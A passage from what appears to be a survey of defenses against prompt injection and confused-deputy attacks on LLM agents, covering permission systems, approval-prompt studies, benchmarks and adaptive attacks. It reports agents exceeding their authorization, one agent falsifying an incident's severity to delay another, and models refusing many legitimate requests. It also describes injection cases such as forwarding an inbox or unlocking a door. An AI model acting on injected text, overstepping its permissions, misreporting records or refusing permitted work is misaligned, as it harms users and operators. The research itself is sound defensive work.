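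SEAgent relies on the assumption that tools come from a trusted supplier and behave as described. A malicious MCP server breaks that assumption if it describes a destructive tool as harmless. ScopeGate relies less on descriptions because its operator lists the tools and values directly, but like SEAgent, it cannot control what a tool does after receiving an approved call.

The two systems also handle missing rules differently. If an operator leaves a tool out of ScopeGate's policy, the tool stops working and someone will probably notice, whereas SEAgent allows an action if the developer forgot to block that dangerous path, and the mistake may go unnoticed. SEAgent's default causes fewer interruptions, but a phone owner who keeps installing new agents and tools would be safer with denial as the default, at least for sensitive tools. Even with default denial, ScopeGate checks only the inputs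 that its policy restricts, so if the policy lists a payment tool without restricting the destination, any destination is allowed.

SEAgent's rule language can describe agents, tools and databases, but it cannot name a user and state what that user may bring about. SEAgent keeps different users' histories apart, which prevents one user from planting instructions for another. That separation would not stop an employee from learning everyone's salary by openly asking an office agent.

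Some actions can bypass a check. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) note that the easiest way to install *Progent*, their system that also checks tool calls, misses tools built into the agent itself. *Progent* also does not cover screen agents, whose taps contain nothing that a rule about payments could match. They suggest restricting taps to the area of an approved app, but they have not built this.

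### Policies written for each task

Progent has a model write a new policy for each task, with rules about tools and their inputs. It blocks any call that no rule allows. A single policy for all tasks would have to be loose enough for the most demanding one.

Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The model writes the first policy after reading only this request and the list of tools, and the policy allows only a search for Alice's email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent Slack messages, so the model proposes a wider policy. One of those messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the model may then propose allowing that too.

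To control these changes, Progent compares the old and new policies with a solver, a program that can work out whether one set of logical conditions implies another. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy may therefore remove permissions freely, but adding any requires approval. The approver can be a person or an automatic rule.

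Using a model to write policies breaks Mellafe Zuvic's principle that no part of a policy should come from a model. Progent reduces the danger by having the model write the first policy before it reads anything untrusted. After that, injected text can lead the model to request more permission but cannot grant it. How much this protects the owner depends on who approves the requests.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% even though the researchers had it approve every request for more permission. The solver therefore prevented nothing, and the 1.0% reflects how well the model wrote policies. Attack success was 2.5% when the first policy was never updated and 0% with manual approval, but for manual approval Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would never accept a malicious address. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval. On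 another benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools that closely resembled legitimate ones.

Shi and colleagues also tested Progent on a coordinator and six specialist agents built with AutoGen, using one policy for the whole group based on the user's request. Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. A shared policy should stop the door attack, because a policy for a web search would not allow the unlocking tool. Progent can instead give each agent its own policy, but the researchers did not test this. Separate policies could have the same problem as separate copies of CaMeL if the lock agent's policy treated the search agent's message as the user's request.

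*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write. It also warns that malicious tool results could cause a policy update to loosen the limits. Progent's approval step prevents this if the approver refuses the update, but it does not help if the first policy was already too broad.

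Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, avoid writing new rules by using the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail already define. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope looks for the least permission that would let the plan run. Let x_v be 1 if the agent receives scope v and 0 if it does not. MiniScope minimizes

Σ cost(v) · x_v

while making sure that at least one granted scope covers each planned call. The cost of a scope is based on how many functions it unlocks. The calculation is needed because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of 37 functions are available through more than one route. MiniScope then asks the owner to grant any missing scope once, for the session or permanently, much as a phone does.

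MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the time a task took. When asked to choose the smallest set of scopes, commercial models were right 70% to 83% of the time and open models 20% to 34%. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that there may be more than one smallest set and that MiniScope's paper doesn't discuss this. Two equally small sets could expose different things.

A greater weakness is that MiniScope finds the least permission needed for the agent's plan, not for the owner's request. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, the owner asks for a reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The plan now includes deletion, so MiniScope requests permission to send and delete messages. The defense works if the owner notices that a reply does not require deletion.

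OAuth scopes are also too broad to prevent some attacks. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that a scope authorizes a type of operation, such as making a transfer, and that no refinement of scopes can specify which transfer the user's task calls for. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could change a call's inputs without exceeding a granted scope, and they leave multi-agent systems to future work.

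### How well people review approvals

Progent and MiniScope rely on an approver, and Zhu and colleagues explicitly assume that the owner makes legitimate decisions. The evidence on approval prompts makes this a weak assumption.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone does not show that users are careless. In a controlled study of 1,053 paid testers, however, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each person's session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

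The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an owner would. Even so, the fall during a session is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop examining requests after seeing too many. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust.

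Some people avoid the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, for example by showing a command that ran a script without showing what the script did. Some reports had both problems.

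Asking owners to write their own rules in advance may not help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who had written policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed actions one at a time. The second group still accepted 40.3% of the overreaching actions they saw.

Anthropic's alternative is to have a model check each action and block the risky ones. In the study with the testers, the model blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that people had approved, while people blocked only 6 that it had allowed. Anthropic has since made this check the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code. Unlike ScopeGate, the check depends on a model's judgment, and it can miss dangerous commands. The study is therefore stronger evidence against relying on tired reviewers than for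 doing without fixed rules.

### What an approval prompt needs to show

Users may make poor approval decisions partly because the prompts give them too little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show only a raw command on one line. The user sees the next step but not who requested it or which earlier steps led to it.

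In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether more information helps. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Injected text leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both acceptable, so the request looks harmless in a prompt that shows only the pending step.

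Eighty volunteers used one of four kinds of prompt, and each made 12 decisions. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Typical decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The inputs, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
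| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect linked to the steps behind it | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People made safer decisions when they could see what had happened earlier, though they took about twice as long. The linked statement's estimated advantage over the plain log was 7.9 percentage points, but the true difference could plausibly be zero. Neither version worked especially well when the danger depended on several intermediate steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with each. The volunteers also expected to judge requests and saw only a dozen, so the study is weak evidence of how someone who faces a hundred prompts in a day would do.

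To help prevent a confused deputy attack, the prompt should name both the agent making the call and the original requester, which is the search agent in the door example. SEAgent has the information to do this, and when a rule requires it to ask the user, it shows the path and a short description of the risk. Hossain and colleagues changed several kinds of information at once, so their study does not show how much the requester's identity would help on its own.

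The information in an approval prompt has to come from software that records what happened, because a misled agent may give a misleading account of its own action. Hossain and colleagues' design also ties each approval to the exact inputs the person reviewed and checks again if those inputs change. The prompt must also appear where the agent cannot respond to it. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* found that screen agents may grant permissions they should refuse or refer to the owner.

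How long an approval lasts also matters. SEAgent's prompts let the user block the action, allow it once or always allow the same pattern. The last choice creates a permanent rule that takes priority in future decisions, so one hurried answer could allow harmful actions indefinitely. MiniScope's option to allow a scope for one session limits the damage from such a mistake.

Asking users to approve whole plans may produce more careful decisions than asking them to approve each command. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are probably disagreements about how to do the work, not security decisions. A plan can't show a recipient or an amount that the agent hasn't found yet, so software would still need to check those values when the agent makes the tool call.

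## How the defenses are tested

A defense can look effective in a test where nothing would have gone wrong without it. To test for confused deputies, researchers must first set up the fault, with a requester who lacks a right and an agent that has it, as in Siu and colleagues' formal condition. They must also decide in advance what the requester is not allowed to cause, and record what the agent does in a real or simulated system, because the agent's own account may be wrong.

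Tests include legitimate requests as controls because a system could stop every attack by refusing everything. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) includes 54 ordinary operations among its 313 test cases, all of which were chosen before any version of the system was tested. *When Approval Becomes Execution* (2026) recommends pairing authorized and unauthorized tasks that look alike, such as sending a document to a compliance officer and sending it outside the company. It also recommends reporting which part failed, for example the model's choice of tool or the service's own check.

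Tests also need to let the attacker improve. Safin and colleagues strengthened their attacker in stages to distinguish real protection from cases where an attack failed only because the attacker lacked a key.

### AgentDojo and InjecAgent

Many of the published results for SEAgent, Progent and CaMeL come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tests prompt injection in simulated versions of an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It combines every user task in an environment with every attacker goal there. The bank has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144 cases, and the four environments together have 629. The attacker's text appears where a stranger could plausibly write, such as in the body of an email.

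The agent chooses its own tools, and the tools change the simulated data. Ordinary code then inspects the result to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it reached the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as the judge, because text that takes over the agent might also take over the judge. They report three measures:

- **Benign utility:** the share of user tasks completed with no attack present.
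- **Utility under attack:** the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- **Targeted attack success:** the share of cases in which the agent reaches the attacker's goal.

A low attack success rate can simply mean that the agent isn't competent enough to carry out the attack. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, possibly because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even after accepting it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a useful baseline, in which researchers give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request to see whether it can achieve it at all.

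*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions, one of which is to unlock the front door, into 1,054 test cases. Each case starts as if the agent had already called a tool and received a reply containing the attacker's instruction. The test scores what the agent tries to do next, without running any tools. If the attacker wants private data, GPT-4 invents the data, and the attack counts only if the agent then sends it on. The main success rate excludes cases where the agent's reply is unusable, so it is based on fewer cases for a model that often produces nonsense.

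In both benchmarks, the party without rights is a stranger whose text the agent reads. Neither benchmark tests an employee openly asking for everyone's salary or a search agent asking a lock agent to open a door. A defense that trusted every user and every other agent could therefore get a perfect score and still allow both requests. The phone benchmark AgentHazard has the same limitation.

### Attempted and completed actions

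Mellafe Zuvic's rates for 27 models count an attack as successful when the model attempts an unauthorized call. AgentDojo counts it when the simulated data shows that the attacker's goal was reached. These are different events, and Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measures them separately. For a request q under policy p:

H(q, p) = C(q) · E(q, p)

C is 1 if the request exceeds what the task permits, E is 1 if the service carries it out, and H is 1 only if harm results.

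Hagverdiyev had five small open models work through 128 scenarios and recorded the request each model made after reading the attacker's text. He then reset the simulated service and submitted the same request under broad permissions and under three schemes that limited permissions to the task. The models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks. The service carried out 1,649 of them under broad permissions and none under the narrower schemes. The other 405 failed even with broad permissions, so they should not count as attacks that a defense stopped.

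The narrower schemes left the models just as misled as before, because the requests were the same. They caused no false denials. But Hagverdiyev wrote each task's permissions by hand, so the experiment shows what harm correct permissions can contain, not whether software could work them out. Hagverdiyev also didn't check whether the agents' final answers to the user were correct.

Results also depend on which step of an attack researchers count as a success. In InjecAgent, an agent based on Llama 2 70B fetched the private data in 97.1% of usable data-theft cases but went on to send it in only 80.4%. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports one rate for the first malicious call and another for the first malicious call that does more than read local data. The defense deliberately allows harmless reading, so the first rate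 alone would make it look worse than it is.

An attack can fail because the model refuses or because the system denies the call, and a single success rate doesn't distinguish the two. A refusal in one trial may not recur with new wording or a new model, while a fixed policy denies the same call however the attacker persuaded the model to make it. An operator can correct a mistaken denial by editing the policy, but no outside check can make a legitimate call that the model refused to make.

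### The same request with different rights

*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of mistake with 135 pairs of requests at a fictional consulting firm. The two requests in each pair differ in one fact supplied by the software around the model. In 45 pairs, an authenticated user asks for something that the session permits in one case but not the other, as in the salary request. The other 90 involve instructions in documents. A model passes a pair only if it acts in the permitted case and not in the forbidden one, so a model that always refuses or always complies scores zero.

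| What the model was told | Both halves correct | Acted in both | Acted in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sources nor permissions | 5.8% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Who wrote each document | 20.1% | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| What the session permits | 45.9% | 15.1% | 37.4% |
| Both | 49.3% | 13.6% | 36.2% |

In the first row, the two halves look identical to the model, so the 5.8% is random variation. Giving the ten models information about permissions made them much less likely to act when they shouldn't but hardly changed how often they acted when they should. A perfect check that blocked every unauthorized call would raise the last row's 49.3% only to 62.9%, because the models failed to complete the remaining legitimate requests.

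Four models, including GPT-5.4, declined 98% to 100% of the unauthorized requests when they had both kinds of information, but they completed only 33% to 61% of the legitimate ones. Reporting only the first figure would make them look nearly perfect. In 22% of 500 reviewed failures, the model refused because the material was sensitive, without citing any rule about who could use it. About 15% of the failures on legitimate requests with both kinds of information came from a limit of five turns per scenario rather than from refusals.

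In SudoBench, the software tells the model what the session permits. *DeputyBench* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) instead puts the fact that determines whether an action is allowed in business records that the agent has to search, and it counts forbidden reading as a violation. For example, a company's policy might forbid opening a new supplier's bank details until someone has verified the supplier. If an agent opens the verification record and the bank details together, then finds that verification failed and refuses to pay, it has still broken the rule, but a test that scored only payments would pass it.

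Such premature reads made up 78.3% of the violations in DeputyBench, and wrong decisions after the agent had enough evidence made up 9.3%. The best of 11 model configurations handled 59.8% of the pairs correctly. Two configurations based on Gemini 4 often read records too early, and two based on GPT-6.2 explicitly refused 31.8% to 45.2% of legitimate requests. Zhao and Lin chose these tasks partly by trying them on models, so the scores don't estimate how agents would do in ordinary work. On 12 tasks with restricted records from a separate set fixed in advance, success rates ranged from 30.6% to 86.1% across models. Naming the checks an agent had to make raised every model's rate to at least 97.2%.

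### Tests in which one agent asks another

The requests in SudoBench and DeputyBench come from people, not other agents. Ji and colleagues used only the front-door example to test SEAgent on requests between agents. Several later studies test such requests more extensively.

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) presents DelegationBench, a benchmark of 516 scenarios set in US federal agencies, covering ten kinds of attack. At each handover from one agent to another, a service that is not a language model checks the stated purpose, the calls the agent makes and the type of output it returns. The three checks stopped all 150 attacks with no false alarms, but Patil built both the benchmark and the defense. In a separate test, 20 of 23 requests reworded by an attacker got past the purpose check, which left the other two checks to limit the damage.

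Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, sent a medical reimbursement claim through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent. Their checks rejected 14 of 15 attacks. The other attack, which widened what the hospital's agent could approve, got through in a test of one component. That component checked who had passed the request to whom, but not whether each step stayed within the permission it had received. In another experiment, a dishonest hospital agent raised the authorized amount from €120 to €9,000 and passed every check because it held a key that all the agents shared.

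Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, gave two agents separate jobs but permissions that covered both. An action counts as a violation if:

permitted ∧ ¬within_delegation ∧ changed_state

The test covers actions that the system allows, that nobody assigned to the agent, and that alter something belonging to the other agent. A program checks all three conditions from logs. This tests what agents do with ambient authority, though it is not quite a confused deputy attack, because no one asks the agent to interfere.

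The result depended heavily on how the test presented the choices. With a competitive goal and a stated payoff, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 trials when the software listed interference as an option and in none when it didn't, although the tool for interfering was always available. A test that presents the choice in only one way could therefore badly misjudge the risk. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 trials.

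Surapani and colleagues outline further tests that would involve more than one company. In one, a company asks another company's agent to verify an invoice, and that agent tries to use its token to open the first company's internal records.

### What zero failures can show

Several of these defenses report no failures at all. Suppose a defense really fails in a fraction p of cases, and that the trials are independent and representative of the cases it will meet. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

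p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Result | Upper bound | What the trials were |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10, Mellafe Zuvic | 26% | Legitimate calls that ScopeGate might have denied |
| 0 of 29, Mellafe Zuvic | 10% | Unauthorized calls by one model in one run |
| 0 of 48, Mellafe Zuvic | 6% | Prepared ways around ScopeGate |
| 0 of 150, Patil | 2% | Attack scenarios in DelegationBench |

Patil's own interval reaches 2.5%, because it is two-sided. Getting the bound down to 1% would take about 300 trials without a failure.

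The bounds for attacks are unreliable as estimates because hand-picked attacks are neither independent nor representative. Many of the 48 attempts on ScopeGate are variations on a few ideas, such as changing the characters in a name, and a check that stops one variation will probably stop the rest. The same 48 attempts had exposed ScopeGate's "not a number" fault, so the final count of zero partly shows that the repair worked. The 29 unauthorized calls were not independent either, because the attacking model could learn from each refusal.

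Donno and colleagues ran five of their attacks 100 times each, and their system rejected all 500 attempts. They point out that these repeated runs do not estimate how often the system would catch other attacks. Hagverdiyev similarly warns that the zero-width intervals around his results do not imply certainty about new tasks.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The actual rates were lower because some cases were evidently much harder than others, but repeated attempts still made success more likely.

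Error rates calculated from a test sample are more useful for false denials, where a defense blocks a legitimate request, than for missed attacks. Researchers could sample legitimate requests from what people ask an agent to do, but a real attacker looks for attacks that the sample missed.

### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses with methods adapted to each one. Attack success rates had been near zero in the original evaluations of most of the defenses, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defenses try to keep the model's attention on the user's request, one by marking which text to trust and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, while adaptive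 attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people defeated the defenses in every scenario.

These defenses all depended on a model recognizing or resisting bad text. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) also tested systems that restrict what an agent can do. Its program revises an attack based only on whether the last version succeeded. On an agent using GPT-4o-mini, five defenses had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero, but the revised attacks succeeded more often against all of them except Progent. Success against PIGuard, a filter for injected text, rose from 0% to 28.0%. Attacks worked much more often when the user's request left the choice of action to whatever the agent would read.

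Narisetty and colleagues got a similar result for Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Average attack success was 25.8% without a defense, 4.2% with Progent, and 2.6% with Progent when the attack was adapted to target the model that updates its policies. The adaptive attack succeeded less often than the ordinary one, probably because it was also less persuasive to the agent, so it was not a hard test. In one of the three environments, no attack succeeded even without a defense, so the results there can't show whether Progent blocks attacks. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1% with Progent. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds security tools of this kind and describe their result as preliminary.

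*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for leaked secrets. Across more than 20,000 adaptive attacks, every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter written in ordinary code let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However, recognizing a secret in a reply is probably easier than deciding whether a payment is proper.

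An attack that fails to improve may just be a poor attack. *RAISED* (2026) tried an adaptive method on its own defense and does not treat the method's lack of progress in most configurations as evidence of robustness. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) found that a more capable automated attacker could reliably mislead models that had seemed robust on public benchmarks. The attacker's goals were harmless actions, so that a model couldn't pass just by recognizing something dangerous. Most published attack rates still come from fixed sets of attacks, according to *AutoPI* (2026).

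### What a proof can guarantee

Testing can reveal faults but cannot show that none remain. Felt and colleagues found 15 vulnerable paths in Android's core apps, but their search could have missed others. A proof covers every case within its assumptions, so the proof for the seL4 kernel rules out any departure of the code from its specification, including those nobody thought to test.

A fixed policy check is small enough to make a similar guarantee realistic. For ScopeGate, the guarantee would be that it never allows a call that breaks its operator's policy. Nobody could have proved this for the early version, because the value "not a number" would have been a counterexample. The guarantee would hold however cleverly an attacker persuaded the model, as long as every call went through the check.

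Patil used a model checker, a program that explores every state a design can reach, on six of SentinelAgent's seven properties. One is that no agent can pass on more authority than it received:

σᵢ₊₁ ⊆ σᵢ

Here σᵢ is the set of actions permitted at step i. The checker explored about 2.7 million states and found no violation. This result applies only to the design, and Patil states that the guarantees depend on correct implementation. The seventh property, that each handover preserves the user's intent, has no such guarantee because it requires interpreting ordinary language.

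Formal methods can also find faults in a design that everyone has implemented correctly. *A2ABreak* (2026) analyzed the Agent2Agent protocol and found eleven vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit even when all the software followed the specification. It also proposed fixes and formally verified three of them.

Proving that a check works correctly does not prove that the information it receives is true. Narisetty and colleagues point out that label-based systems usually trust whatever the user enters, so a user who pastes in a stranger's text gives it a trusted label. One such system, FIDES, also treats unlabeled text as trusted. The €9,000 claim passed checks that assumed every holder of the shared key was honest.

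*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that agents went beyond what the user had authorized in 19.2% of 6,864 trials. In controlled comparisons, they did so more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious injections (17.6%). These results give reason to doubt SEAgent's assumption that agents exceed their permissions only when malicious input prompts them. A rule that looks for an untrusted source earlier in the chain would not apply if there were none.

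A defense can also enforce the policy perfectly and still permit harm. In Kanchi's experiments, two defenses blocked every action an agent took against the other agent's work. In a simulated security team, this reduced the other agent's avoidable missed deadlines from 15 and 14 in 40 trials to at most one. But an agent could still delay the other by exaggerating the severity of its own incident, which moved that incident ahead in the queue. The agent had permission to edit the incident's record, and neither defense detected the false entry.
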